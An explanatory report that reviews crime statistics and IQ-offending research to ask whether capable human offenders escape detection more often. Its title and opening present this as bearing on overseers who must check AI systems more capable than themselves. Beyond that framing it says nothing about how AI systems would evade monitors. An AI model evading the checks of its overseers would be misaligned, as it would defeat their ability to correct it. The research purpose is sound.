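# Do capable offenders escape detection? Evidence from human crime and its bearing on AI oversight

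## What does it mean to escape detection, and how often does anyone manage it?

In the study of crime, detection means discovering an offence or who committed it. Many offences are never discovered, and luck may be only part of the reason. People with more intelligence, skill, knowledge, access, money or hired help may also get away with more. This report uses "capability" for all of these, though a person can have some without the others. For example, a finance director has access to a company's accounts but may be a bad liar.

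How often offenders escape detection matters to police forces, tax offices and employers, and also to people who oversee artificial intelligence, who may have to check systems more capable than they are. Human crime provides a long record of overseers trying to catch people cleverer or better placed than themselves, but that record consists mostly of offenders who were caught. An embezzler whom nobody ever suspected does not appear in court files or prison surveys, so any account of how well capable people hide has to begin with what the official figures leave out.

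### From the offence to the conviction

An offender can escape at several points. Suppose a bookkeeper steals from her employer. For her to be convicted, someone must notice that money is missing and report the loss instead of writing it off. Investigators must then trace the loss to her and not to a supplier or a software error. Finally, prosecutors must decide that the evidence supports a charge and prove that charge in court.

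Different kinds of capability could help her at each step. Her knowledge of the accounts affects whether anyone notices the loss. Her seniority affects whether the firm reports it, since the firm may prefer a quiet resignation to a scandal. Money buys a good lawyer, who helps a great deal at trial but not in hiding the loss. A finding that rich defendants are acquitted more often would therefore not show whether rich offenders are harder to discover.

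The steps multiply:

P(conviction) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(traced) × P(charged) × P(proved)

Each factor is the chance that a case passes that stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. In a made-up example where that chance is 70% at every stage, about 17% of cases pass them all. At 60%, about 8% do. So a modest advantage at each stage, too small to stand out at any one of them, roughly halves the overall risk.

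Researchers and police forces count offences as detected or solved at different stages, so their rates are easy to misread. Detection probability is the share of offences, or of offenders, that the victim or the authorities discover. These shares can differ, since a burglar who breaks into thirty houses and goes to prison for the last one is a detected offender with many unsolved offences. British police statistics once used "detection" for a later stage. Before April 2013, it meant a case that police had resolved with a charge, a caution or something similar, according to the technical annex to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales*. American police use the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they count as solved, usually through an arrest and occasionally by "exceptional means", as when the suspect has died. None of these rates includes the undetected share,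 the part of all offending that never enters any official record.

### How often ordinary offenders get away with it

The first stage has no official figure, because a survey of victims can count only the crimes that victims know about. Surveys measure reporting much better. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) presents the results of a large American household survey that asks people what crimes they have suffered and whether the police heard of them. The police heard of 41% of burglaries, 25% of thefts in the survey's "other theft" category and 73% of robberies. The robbery figure was 42% a year earlier, and the jump is probably due in part to the 2024 sample, which was half the usual size. The survey leaves out homicide because its victims cannot be interviewed. Most of the reasons victims keep quiet have nothing to do with how clever the offender was. Victims may fear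 reprisal, not want to get the offender into trouble, expect nothing from the police or think the matter trivial.

According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), American police cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes and 17.4% of the property crimes reported to them in 2025. Tapp and Coen's nearest matching reporting rates are 60% for violent crime excluding simple assault and 30% for property crime. Multiplying the reporting rates by the clearance rates gives overall clearance rates of a little under 30% for serious violent crime and about 5% for property crime.

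This arithmetic is rough because the years differ by one and the household survey leaves out thefts from shops and other businesses. The two American sources also differ in what they measure and sometimes in the trends they show, according to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025). But the property figure would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the typical theft to have an even chance of leading to an arrest.

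The FBI's summary gives clearances only for those two broad groups. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives police outcomes for individual offences, and they vary widely.

| Offences recorded in the year to March 2026 | Police closed the case without a suspect | Police brought a charge or summons by the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | – | 61.5% |
| Robbery | 50.3% | 10.5% |
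| Residential burglary | 72.4% | 5.0% |
| Vehicle offences | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| Shoplifting | 52.7% | 23.2% |
| All theft | 69.4% | 9.1% |
| All offences with a direct victim | 40.9% | 7.3% |

These charge rates are snapshots, and they rise as police finish their cases. Of the homicides that police recorded in the year to March 2023, 58.2% had led to a charge when the Home Office first published the figures and 77.6% by the latest update. The burglary rate cannot rise as much, because police have already closed nearly three quarters of the cases with nobody to charge. These rates also cover only the crimes that reach the police. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the equivalent household survey for England and Wales, and its *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) puts the reported share at 36%, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Combined with the 7.3% charge rate, that makes fewer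 than three charges for every hundred crimes, though, as in the American case, the two figures don't cover the same set of crimes.

Fraud is worse by an order of magnitude. The year to March 2025 is the latest with full police outcomes, because a change of reporting system has since interrupted the recorded figures. From that year's survey, ONS estimated that individuals suffered 4.2 million frauds and that one in eight reached the police or Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. The authorities recorded 1,225,778 frauds, about three quarters of them reported by two industry bodies. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows that police forces received 50,715 of these to investigate, double the number the year before, partly because of one very large case in London. That year 5,530 frauds, some from earlier years, led to a charge or summons.

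That is less than 0.5% of recorded frauds, or about one charge for every 760 frauds in the household survey. Even the second ratio overstates how often household frauds lead to a charge, because the 5,530 charges include frauds against businesses and the survey does not. In its *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which audits official figures, called fraud against businesses the main gap in the data. The best available estimate, from the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), is about 6 million such frauds a year across the United Kingdom.

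Even a mediocre fraudster working from another country has several advantages that help explain those figures, so the figures are not good evidence of brilliance. ONS found that in 79% of frauds against individuals, the victim had no contact with the offender and so could not describe them. The Home Office estimates that more than two thirds of cases have an international element. The national bureau passes a report to a police force only when it contains a viable lead. Doig, Levi and Luker (2025), in *Will the future policing of fraud be "a fundamental shift…"*, point to how few resources police had to investigate fraud.

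Most single offences go unpunished, whoever commits them, so one escape is little evidence of capability. If a theft carries a 5% risk, halving that risk raises the chance of escape only from 95% to 97.5%. A recorded homicide has a 78% chance of leading to a charge, and halving that risk would raise the chance of escape from 22% to 61%. Any effect of capability should be easiest to see where ordinary offenders usually fail, or among people who offend repeatedly, for whom small risks add up.

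### Offending less, choosing well, and evading

If people who score high on intelligence tests have fewer arrests, there are at least three possible explanations, and writers on the subject easily confuse them.

Capable people may offend less, perhaps because they have more to lose. In that case, arrest figures are a fair guide to who breaks the law, and capable offenders are not escaping detection more often than others.

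Or capable offenders may offend as often as anyone else but choose offences that police rarely solve. Organised criminals see fraud as a "low-risk, high-reward activity", according to the Home Office's strategy, and official figures support this view. Police charge someone in 23% of recorded shoplifting cases and in fewer than 0.5% of recorded frauds. The Home Office compiles the two rates differently, so the roughly fiftyfold difference is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, a criminal who switched from shoplifting to fraud would face a far smaller risk of being charged per recorded offence without getting any better at hiding.

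Evasion in the strict sense means that capable people commit the same offence as others, in similar conditions, and the authorities catch them less often.

All of these can be true at once, but they call for different responses. If capable people offend less, extra scrutiny of them is wasted. If they drift towards fraud because it is safe, the remedy is to hire more fraud investigators, who will also catch less capable fraudsters. Evasion is harder to address, because doing more of the same checks may only catch more of the clumsy offenders.

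The boundary between choice and evasion is less clear than this suggests, and how much evasion a study finds depends on how finely it divides offences. Suppose a cashier pockets notes from the till and a treasurer diverts a payment. A study could count both cases as employee theft. The treasurer's lower risk of detection would then look like evasion, when it comes from holding a job that offers a less visible kind of theft.

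### What a gap in arrests can show

A hypothetical study compares 1,000 people of ordinary capability with 1,000 of high capability, however it measures capability. In the ordinary group, 100 people (10%) offend, and police arrest 30 of them (30%). In the capable group, 50 people (5%) offend, and police arrest 10 of them (20%).

A researcher with only the arrest records sees 30 against 10, a threefold gap. It is tempting to say that the capable are three times as law-abiding, or three times as good at escaping. Both are wrong. Arrests per head equal the offending rate times the detection probability per offender (with arrest as the test of detection), so the gap is the product of two ratios:

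30 / 10 = (10% / 5%) × (30% / 20%) = 2 × 1.5

Offending accounts for a factor of 2 and detection for a factor of 1.5, but the researcher sees only the combined threefold difference in arrests and can't work out the two factors from that alone. With the ordinary group fixed at 100 offenders and 30 arrests, every row below gives the same 10 arrests in the capable group.

| What is going on in the capable group | Offenders | Share arrested | Arrests |
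|---|---|---|---|
| Less offending and a lower risk of arrest | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Less offending, same risk | 33 | 30% | 10 |
| Same offending, lower risk | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Twice the offending, very low risk | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Hardly any offending, certain arrest | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The last two rows are far-fetched, but the arrest records don't rule them out. More arrest records would let us measure the threefold gap more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in detection.

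Even knowing the true split would not by itself show evasion. Suppose there are only two kinds of offence, one that leads to arrest 40% of the time and one that leads to arrest 10% of the time, whoever commits them. If two thirds of ordinary offenders commit the riskier offence and one third the safer one, police arrest 30% of them. If those proportions are reversed for capable offenders, police arrest 20%. The difference in offences produces the whole factor of 1.5, without any evasion by either group.

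### Why prisoners cannot settle it, and what might

A study that samples only prisoners cannot show how offenders who are caught differ from those who escape detection, because everyone in the sample was caught. A researcher who tests the intelligence of a thousand inmates would also need to look at offenders who escaped detection to learn whether the two groups differ.

Comparing the inmates with the general public does not fix this problem. In the example above, capable people make up a third of the offenders (50 of 150) but only a quarter of those arrested (10 of 40), so arrest data make offenders look less capable than they are. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases it leaves out. The differential detection hypothesis holds that this bias explains the low average test scores of known offenders, because police catch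 less intelligent offenders more often. The hypothesis can be partly true. In the example, arrests exaggerate the difference in offending between more and less capable people, but a real difference remains.

Police statistics have a milder form of the same fault. The Home Office notes that shoplifting cases often enter the record because staff have already stopped the thief, which helps explain why shoplifting has a much higher charge rate than other thefts. ONS describes the reporting of shoplifting as very low, so the charge rate leaves out most thefts from shops. The problem is more extreme for drug offences. Police closed only 9.4% of recorded drug offences without identifying a suspect in the year to March 2025, but that figure excludes all the drug use they never discovered.

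Changes in how police record crimes can also shift the charge rate when offenders' chances of being charged have hardly changed. In April 2025 the Home Office reminded forces that a shop theft with force or threats counts as a robbery. Recorded robberies of businesses rose by 91%. Police bring charges in 18.7% of these cases but only 6.2% of personal robberies, so the change in mix helped raise the charge rate for all robbery from 7.5% to 10.5%. If the mix had stayed the same, the rate would have risen to about 8.7%.

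Victim surveys avoid part of the problem because they include crimes that nobody reported to the police. But they are little help in measuring how capable offenders are. A burglary victim can report the date and the value of what was stolen, but doesn't know how well the burglar did at school.

Researchers have found better methods, including the self-report study, which asks people in confidence what offences they have committed. Comparing the answers with arrest records lets researchers measure offending and detection separately, which they cannot do from the arrest gap alone. The method relies on the honesty and memory of people who have admitted to breaking rules, and the most practised concealers may also conceal things from interviewers.

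Random audits avoid that reliance. An auditor picks people at random, examines all of them closely, and compares the violations found with those that ordinary enforcement finds. Tax authorities are the main users of these audits, which show how common cheating is among people who had given no grounds for suspicion, although they still miss any cheating the auditor fails to find.

Scrutiny sometimes rises suddenly for reasons unrelated to any particular suspect, as when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to hire new auditors. The offences that surface afterwards give some idea of how many had gone unnoticed. Of all the offences known by then, the share detected before scrutiny rose is an estimate of the ordinary probability of detecting an offence. This estimate is too high because the new scrutiny never finds everything, and it is furthest off for offenders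 whose concealment also defeats the new examiners.

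## Do more intelligent people commit fewer crimes, or are they only convicted less?

Known offenders score lower on intelligence tests than other people, usually by 8 to 10 IQ points, according to Bradley Wright's encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*. The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The correlation between IQ and crime is about −0.20, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that IQ is associated with about 4% of the variation in offending. This relationship is far too weak to predict what any one person will do, but it is compatible with large differences between groups.

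The early research was poor. Fifty studies from 1910 to 1914 classed, on average, 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded". In 1931 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees and found almost no difference, and for decades most criminologists dismissed the subject. Hirschi and Hindelang (1977) revived it when they reviewed the evidence and found that IQ was at least as closely related to official delinquency as class or race.

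The early counts also had the selection bias of all prison studies. Researchers in Scandinavia have since avoided part of this bias by starting with the test scores of whole generations of young men and then identifying the minority who acquired a criminal record.

### Swedish conscripts and their brothers

Sweden used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all its young men for military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime…*, linked the scores of 700,514 men, on a nine-point scale, to their convictions for violence between 1973 and 2009. Among the full brothers in the study, the 6.6% with such a conviction averaged 3.9 on the test, and the rest averaged 5.2.

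To measure the link, Frisell and colleagues used probit regression, which treats each man's risk as a position on a bell curve:

P(conviction) = Φ(a − 0.19 × score)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and *a* sets the general level of risk. Each extra point on the test moves a man 0.19 standard deviations towards lower risk. If a man with the middling score of 5 had a 6% risk of conviction, a man two points below him, which is one standard deviation on this test, would have a risk of about 12%, and a man two points above him just under 3%.

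A bad home could produce this pattern even if intelligence had no effect, by both lowering boys' scores and making them violent. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town only changed the coefficient from −0.19 to −0.18. But those are crude measures of a childhood, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, in effect testing whether the one with the lower score was more likely to have a conviction. This comparison removes the influence of anything the brothers share completely, such as their parents' income or the street they grew up on.

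Between full brothers the coefficient fell to −0.10. In the illustration, the risks of 12% and just under 3% become roughly 9% and 4%.

Part of that fall comes from error in the test scores. Subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes much of the true ability they share but none of the error. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, with a test of ordinary reliability, the figure for full brothers would be between −0.14 and −0.17 even if family background played no part. The actual figure of −0.10 is weaker, so family background explains some of the link, though not most of it. The results for half-brothers fit this explanation, at −0.13 for those who grew up together and −0.16 for those who grew up apart.

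Comparing brothers does not control for influences that they share only about as much as they share intelligence, including the direct effects of genes and perhaps traits such as impulsiveness. This matters because genes do seem to link crime and test scores. *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research on more than a million Swedish men in which genes shared by father and son explained why the sons of offenders scored lower.

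Comparing brothers also leaves nearly all of any difference in detection in place. Suppose two brothers are equally violent, and the less intelligent one is easier to convict. Controlling for their shared childhood doesn't remove the resulting difference in convictions. Frisell and colleagues think something like this probably happens, because less able violent offenders may be easier to identify, less deceptive, and worse at coping with interrogation and trial. They don't estimate how much of the −0.10 this accounts for, and they couldn't do so from court records alone.

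### How much evasion the Finnish figures would need

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen et al., 2015) compared the intelligence scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. The blog post *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) gives the sample as 21,513 men and quotes the main result, which is that felony convictions by age 21 were 3.6 times as common among men in the bottom three of nine score categories as among men in the top three.

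If evasion alone explained that ratio of 3.6, both groups would commit felonies equally often, and courts that convicted 60% of low-scoring offenders would convict only about 17% of high-scoring ones. Among repeat offenders, the difference in risk per offence would have to be even larger. A man who commits ten offences at a 10% risk each has a 65% chance of at least one conviction, and at a 5% risk he still has a 40% chance. It is hard to believe that clever teenagers have so large an advantage, but a modest one is plausible. For example, if low scorers were 2.4 times as likely to offend, and low-scoring offenders were 1.5 times as likely to be convicted, the ratio would also be 3.6.

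The Finnish test scores give some reason to doubt that bright offenders mainly talk their way out of trouble. If they did, verbal scores should predict convictions better than mathematical or spatial scores. In the passage that Thompson quotes, Schwartz and colleagues report no evidence that verbal weakness mattered more. This is only weak evidence, because people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others.

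Recorded crime fell fairly steadily as scores rose, except at the two ends. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, Stewart-Williams describes slightly less crime among the very lowest scorers than among those just above them, and a levelling off, or even a slight rise, at the very top. If evasion simply improved with scores, recorded crime should have kept falling. But the top category on a conventional nine-point scale holds only about 4% of people, which here would be some 860 men, few of them with convictions, so a handful of cases could change the trend there.

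In *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, Mears and Cochran (2013) found less offending among Americans with low or high IQs than among those in between. They used data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and matched people who had different IQ scores but similar backgrounds. They warn that differences in social class may still distort such estimates. If few poor children score very high and few rich ones very low, there are few similar people to match.

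### What people admit to

Self-report studies measure offending without relying on police or court records. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber, 1993) studied 13-year-old boys in a project that followed children at high risk of delinquency. Wright reports that the sample was 430 boys in Pittsburgh, and that IQ correlated at −0.22 with the delinquency they admitted. Boys who admitted serious acts, such as stealing cars or breaking into buildings, scored 8 to 10 IQ points lower than boys who did not. The link remained after Lynam and colleagues allowed for race, class and how hard the boys seemed to try on the IQ test.

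Scott Menard and Barbara Morse found a weaker link when they questioned 257 high school students in San Diego. IQ had a correlation of −0.08 with minor offences and −0.16 with serious ones, which they dismissed as negligible. Hirschi and Hindelang, however, concluded that IQ was more closely related to self-reported delinquency than either class or race was. Self-reports can include offenders who were never caught, so evasion can't be the whole explanation for the link.

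Differential detection could still explain part of the link between low IQ and crime. IQ tends to correlate somewhat more strongly with official records than with self-reports, as the hypothesis predicts, but several other things would produce the same difference. Surveys of teenagers count truancy and petty theft, which rarely lead to court and have little to do with IQ. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* recounts early work by the psychologist Terrie Moffitt in which delinquents who had started in childhood and kept going scored 17 IQ points below other young people, while those who offended only in adolescence scored 1 point below. Persistent offenders give the police many chances to catch them, so they will be over-represented in police records even if every offender runs the same risk per offence. Wright also suggests that officials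 may treat suspects of low intelligence more harshly once they are caught, which would add to their convictions even if they were no easier to catch.

Surveys that ask people about their own offences can also mislead if intelligent offenders are less honest in their answers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people of ordinary intelligence offend, and 100 out of 1,000 highly intelligent people do too. Police arrest 30 of the ordinary offenders and 20 of the intelligent ones, so the intelligent offenders escape arrest more often. But if 90 of the ordinary offenders admit their offences to a researcher and only 60 of the intelligent ones do, the survey shows the same 1.5-fold gap as the arrests. The researcher then wrongly concludes that intelligent people offend less and that police detect both groups equally well.

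Survey results can mislead if ordinary offenders are more likely than intelligent ones to forget their crimes or misread the questions. Suppose 100 ordinary people and 50 intelligent people offend, and police arrest 30% of each group, or 30 and 15 people. If 60 of the ordinary offenders and 45 of the intelligent ones admit offending, the ordinary group has twice as many arrests but only 1.33 times as many admitted offenders. A researcher who relies on the survey would wrongly conclude that the intelligent offenders were better at avoiding arrest. A better design compares arrests and admissions for the same people, as *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) did, although lying can distort that comparison too.

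### Offences that come with education and a good job

Almost all of this evidence concerns violence, theft and vandalism, much of it by young people. Few 21-year-olds have jobs that would let them falsify a company's accounts. Wright points out that intelligent people may have more opportunities for white-collar crime and may also feel surer of getting away with it, so the pattern could be quite different among older offenders in more senior jobs.

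A Dutch survey suggests that more educated people are more likely to commit tax fraud. *The effects of education on crime* (Groot and Maassen van den Brink, 2004) used answers from 2,951 people questioned in 1996. The respondents typed their answers about offences into a computer, out of the interviewer's sight.

| Admitted for the year 1995 | Primary school only | Intermediate vocational | Higher vocational | University |
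|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud | 1.0% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Theft at work | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Fare dodging | 4.4% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| Shoplifting | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Assault | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After adjustment for age, sex, parents' education and several other factors, each extra year of schooling was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in the chance of admitting tax fraud, which is large relative to the average chance of 2.3%. For shoplifting, the chance fell by 0.3 points with each extra year, and for vandalism and violence it fell by 0.2 points each.

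Schooling is not the same as test intelligence, and the tax result rests on only about 64 people who admitted the offence. A bigger problem is that educated people tend to earn more, so they have more tax to evade and are more likely to have to file a return. Groot and Maassen van den Brink did not adjust for income. They also suggest that educated people may know more about how to commit tax fraud, but their survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of opportunity.

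It is also unclear whether everyone was equally frank. Only 41% of the people approached gave an interview. At the end, the interviewer asked respondents whether they had answered honestly. Their replies were not reliably related to how much they had admitted, but anyone who had lied earlier could have lied again here. Better-educated respondents disapproved slightly less of breaking the rules, so they may simply have found tax fraud less embarrassing to admit.

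Differences in opportunity matter less when everyone in a study has the opportunity. Eugster, Kallunki and colleagues (2021), in *IQ and corporate insiders’ decisions to time insider and outsider trading*, studied male corporate insiders in Sweden. Insiders are people such as directors and senior managers, who may know how their firm is doing before investors do, whether or not they abuse that knowledge. Those with higher IQs were less likely to sell their own firm's shares just before an unusual fall in the price, and less likely to sell in large amounts at such times. But they were better at choosing when to buy shares in other firms. They could evidently time a trade, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for why they sold their own firm's shares less often before these falls.

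This pattern resembles the usual link between intelligence and law-abidingness, but a well-timed sale does not prove a crime. An insider may sell to buy a house and be lucky with the date. Even if many of these sales did exploit private information, the more intelligent men could have avoided them out of honesty, or out of caution because they understood how bad a suspicious sale looks. More intelligent insiders who did exploit private information might also have hidden it better, so trading records could understate what they did.

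Money seems to matter as well. Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues (2018), in *Do an insider’s wealth and income matter…*, found that less wealthy Swedish insiders were more likely than rich ones to sell shares before the price fell. The tendency was particularly strong among insiders with a criminal history, which Kallunki and colleagues took as a sign of willingness to take risks.

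## Among people who admit offences, are the more intelligent arrested less often?

Researchers can test the differential detection hypothesis directly by taking people who admit to about the same amount of offending and comparing the intelligence scores of those the police have caught with the scores of the rest. If police mostly catch the less intelligent, the uncaught group should score higher.

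The strong version of the hypothesis is that offenders are as intelligent as everyone else and only seem less intelligent because police catch the slower ones. If so, undetected offenders should score at least as high as people who don't offend. In a weaker version, offenders do score lower on average, but uneven detection exaggerates the difference. The gap between caught and uncaught offenders may then be only a point or two, which would take a very large sample to detect.

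### Thirteen-year-olds in Dunedin

Moffitt and Silva examined this question among children in the Dunedin Study, which has followed about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s. At 13, the children took a Wechsler test, a standard IQ test with verbal and non-verbal parts, and reported their own delinquency. The delinquency questionnaire covered minor rule-breaking as well as illegal acts, according to the Dunedin Study's *Publications* page.

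Moffitt and Silva compared children whose delinquency the police knew about with children who admitted delinquency of similar amount and seriousness but were unknown to the police. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored significantly below children who were not delinquent. Raine, Yaralian and colleagues (2002), in *Spatial but not verbal cognitive deficits at age 3 years*, put the shortfall at about 6 points of verbal IQ and 5 points of performance IQ (tasks such as puzzles and block designs). The shortfall was similar whether or not the police had caught the child.

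This counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis. If police had merely been catching the less intelligent delinquents, those they missed should have scored like the law-abiding children, but they did not.

Planning ahead and stopping to think, which psychologists call executive functions, may be more useful than IQ for avoiding police detection. In *Neuropsychological assessment of executive functions in self-reported delinquents*, Moffitt and Henry (1989) gave the same cohort five tests of these abilities. Delinquents known to the police did no worse than undetected delinquents who had admitted as much offending. The study adds a second measure of ability but uses the same children, so anything odd about them or their answers affects both papers.

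The groups were probably too small to show a modest difference. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so with *n* children in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

standard error = 15 × √(2/n)

Another paper on the cohort used data from 678 of the children at age 13. If police knew one in ten of them, and the matched group was equally large, *n* would be 68 and the standard error about 2.6 points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so a true gap of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The study therefore can't rule out the modest version. The case against the full-strength version is unaffected, because it rests on the undetected delinquents scoring significantly lower than the non-delinquents.

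Thirteen is also an odd age to look for skilled evasion. Children who steal sweets or break windows rarely plan much, and whether the police hear of it may depend on whether a shopkeeper feels like reporting it. In *Neuropsychological Tests Predicting Persistent Male Delinquency* (1994), Moffitt, Lynam and Silva followed the cohort's boys to 18. They found that poor test scores at 13 predicted offending that had begun before that age and persisted, but were unrelated to delinquency that began in adolescence. A comparison at 13 therefore leaves out the many offenders who started later, whose scores were ordinary and who might have been better at avoiding the police.

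### American men in their twenties and thirties

Most of the evidence on older offenders comes from one American survey, the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health). It began in 1994–95 with a nationally representative sample of pupils, most of whom were between 24 and 32 by the fourth round of interviews in 2007–08. They had answered questions about their own offences and arrests, and taken a vocabulary test that researchers use as a measure of verbal intelligence.

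*The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used the survey to study "criminal success", meaning committing crimes and escaping detection and arrest. People with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes.

An earlier paper on the same survey gives an idea of how large the advantage might be. Beaver, DeLisi and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of racial discrimination in criminal justice processing*, were studying racial disparities, but their model of who gets arrested also included verbal scores. For 3,029 white and Black men, it was

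log-odds of any arrest = a − 0.111 × verbal score + 0.136 × admitted violence + terms for age and race

Among men who admit the same violence, each extra standard deviation of verbal score, equal to 15 points on the usual IQ scale, multiplies the odds of arrest by 0.89. The odds are the chance of having an arrest divided by the chance of having none. For a man whose chance of arrest would otherwise be 41%, close to the sample's average, a score one standard deviation higher means a chance of about 38%. Admitted violence is measured on a scale built from 22 questions asked over the four rounds of interviews.

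Beaver and colleagues fitted similar models for incarceration. The table shows their coefficients converted into probabilities, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals are approximate because the published standard errors are rounded.

| Outcome, for men admitting the same violence | Starting probability | With a verbal score one standard deviation higher | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 41% | 38% | 35–42% |
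| Any incarceration | 22% | 20% | 18–21% |
| Incarceration, among men with an arrest | 55% | 51% | 44–57% |

The range for arrest includes zero, but the range for incarceration among all the men does not. The incarceration coefficient is −0.142 with a standard error of 0.05, which would ordinarily be statistically significant, although the paper's table doesn't mark it as such.

The paper's title wrongly presents a statistically non-significant result as a finding of no effect. After the adjustments, Black men's odds of arrest were 13% higher than white men's, with a range from about 19% lower to 57% higher, so substantial discrimination remains possible. The data are also compatible with verbal intelligence giving no advantage at the arrest stage, or an advantage twice as large as the estimate.

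These are lifetime risks, so the advantage per offence is small in absolute terms. For a man who has committed ten offences, a 41% chance of at least one arrest corresponds to a risk of about 5.1% per offence, and a 38% chance to about 4.7%.

Beaver and colleagues' estimate is also small enough that the Add Health and Dunedin findings can both be right. In a model like theirs, a coefficient of −0.111 implies that men who have been arrested score about 0.11 standard deviations, or 1.7 IQ points, lower than equally violent men who have not. A study comparing two groups needs nearly 1,300 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small, and the whole Dunedin sample was 678 children. Moffitt and Silva could have missed even the largest gap within the range, about 3.7 points.

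### What else could explain the American result

Higher scorers may have been arrested less often for reasons other than hiding their offences well. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found that delinquents who did better at school were less likely to have been arrested, even after adjusting for self-control and for how delinquent they were. Good students may be more careful, but an officer who catches two boys with stolen goods may also take the one with good grades home to his parents and the other to the station. In that case the police have detected both boys, and the better student avoids arrest because the officer was lenient.

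Where people live matters too. If police patrol poor districts more heavily and people there have lower verbal scores on average, intelligence will seem to protect offenders who in fact benefit from living in less heavily policed areas. In *IQ and Delinquency: The Differential Detection Hypothesis Revisited*, Yun and Lee (2013) tested whether the link between verbal scores and arrest among Add Health's persistent delinquents depended on how disadvantaged the neighbourhood was. Beaver and colleagues accounted for poverty only crudely, by whether the respondent's family had received public assistance such as welfare, which was itself related to arrest.

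Respondents reported both their offences and their arrests themselves. The model overstates how well high scorers avoid arrest if they are more likely than others to hide both their violence and their arrests from the interviewer, and understates it if they hide only the violence.

These papers all use the same survey, so they are not independent checks on one another, and the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. *Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing* (Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) also found a link between IQ and criminal involvement, again in Add Health. If that survey interviewed an unusual set of young people, or if its vocabulary test measures family background as much as intelligence, every paper that uses it has the same flaw.

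### Different offences, different risks

Offenders matched on the amount of crime they admit may still commit different kinds of crime. In *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest*, Altikriti (2023) calls this the differential offenses hypothesis and tests it on 3,605 people from Add Health and 1,354 from Pathways to Desistance, a study of young people found guilty of serious offences in Philadelphia and Phoenix.

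Altikriti traced two indirect routes from intelligence to arrest. People with higher scores committed less aggressive crime, which lowered their chance of arrest. They also committed more property crime, which raised it. The total indirect effect is the sum of the two routes:

indirect effect = (effect of IQ on aggression × effect of aggression on arrest) + (effect of IQ on property crime × effect of property crime on arrest)

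With made-up numbers, the effect of IQ on arrest through aggressive offending might be −0.10 × 0.30 = −0.030, and the effect through property offending 0.08 × 0.25 = +0.020. These sum to −0.010, so a researcher with a single measure of offending would conclude that differences in offending hardly matter. Any remaining link between IQ and arrest would then look like evasion.

We can roughly estimate how much the mix of offences could distort a comparison from American police figures, which suggest that about 30% of serious violent crimes and 5% of property crimes end in a clearance. Suppose two offenders each admit ten offences and are equally good at hiding. One, with four violent crimes and six thefts, has about an 82% chance of at least one arrest, while the other, with two violent crimes and eight thefts, has about a 67% chance. That 15-point gap is much larger than the 3-point difference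 implied by Beaver and colleagues' coefficient.

In Beaver and colleagues' own model, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction, because they controlled for violence but not theft. If Altikriti is right, higher-scoring men have committed more thefts than lower-scoring men with the same level of violence. Each theft is another chance of arrest, so the coefficient would understate the higher-scoring men's advantage in avoiding arrest per offence.

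The link between higher scores and more property crime is surprising and may not hold elsewhere. In the Dutch survey, people with more schooling admitted to less shoplifting. But "property crime" is a broad category and could include theft from an employer, which the better educated admitted more often.

### Why rearrest is a poor test

Pathways to Desistance also estimated how IQ relates to the rate of rearrest at any given time among young offenders whom the police had not yet arrested again. This rate was 5% lower for each unit increase in the IQ measure (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.98).

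A hazard ratio of 0.95 means that if 60% of one group were back in custody by a certain date, about 58% of the other group would be too. The difference between very high and very low scorers would be larger, by an amount that depends on the size of the unit the ratio is based on, but the researchers concluded that IQ may play only a minor role in reoffending.

Even a precise figure for rearrest would not show how much of the difference is due to evasion, because rearrest also depends on whether a person offends again. The Pathways analysis adjusted for stable differences in criminality, which should remove part of the difference in offending, but not the part that arises because people change. If brighter young men are more likely to get a job at 19 and give up crime, for example, their rearrest rate will be lower without any evasion.

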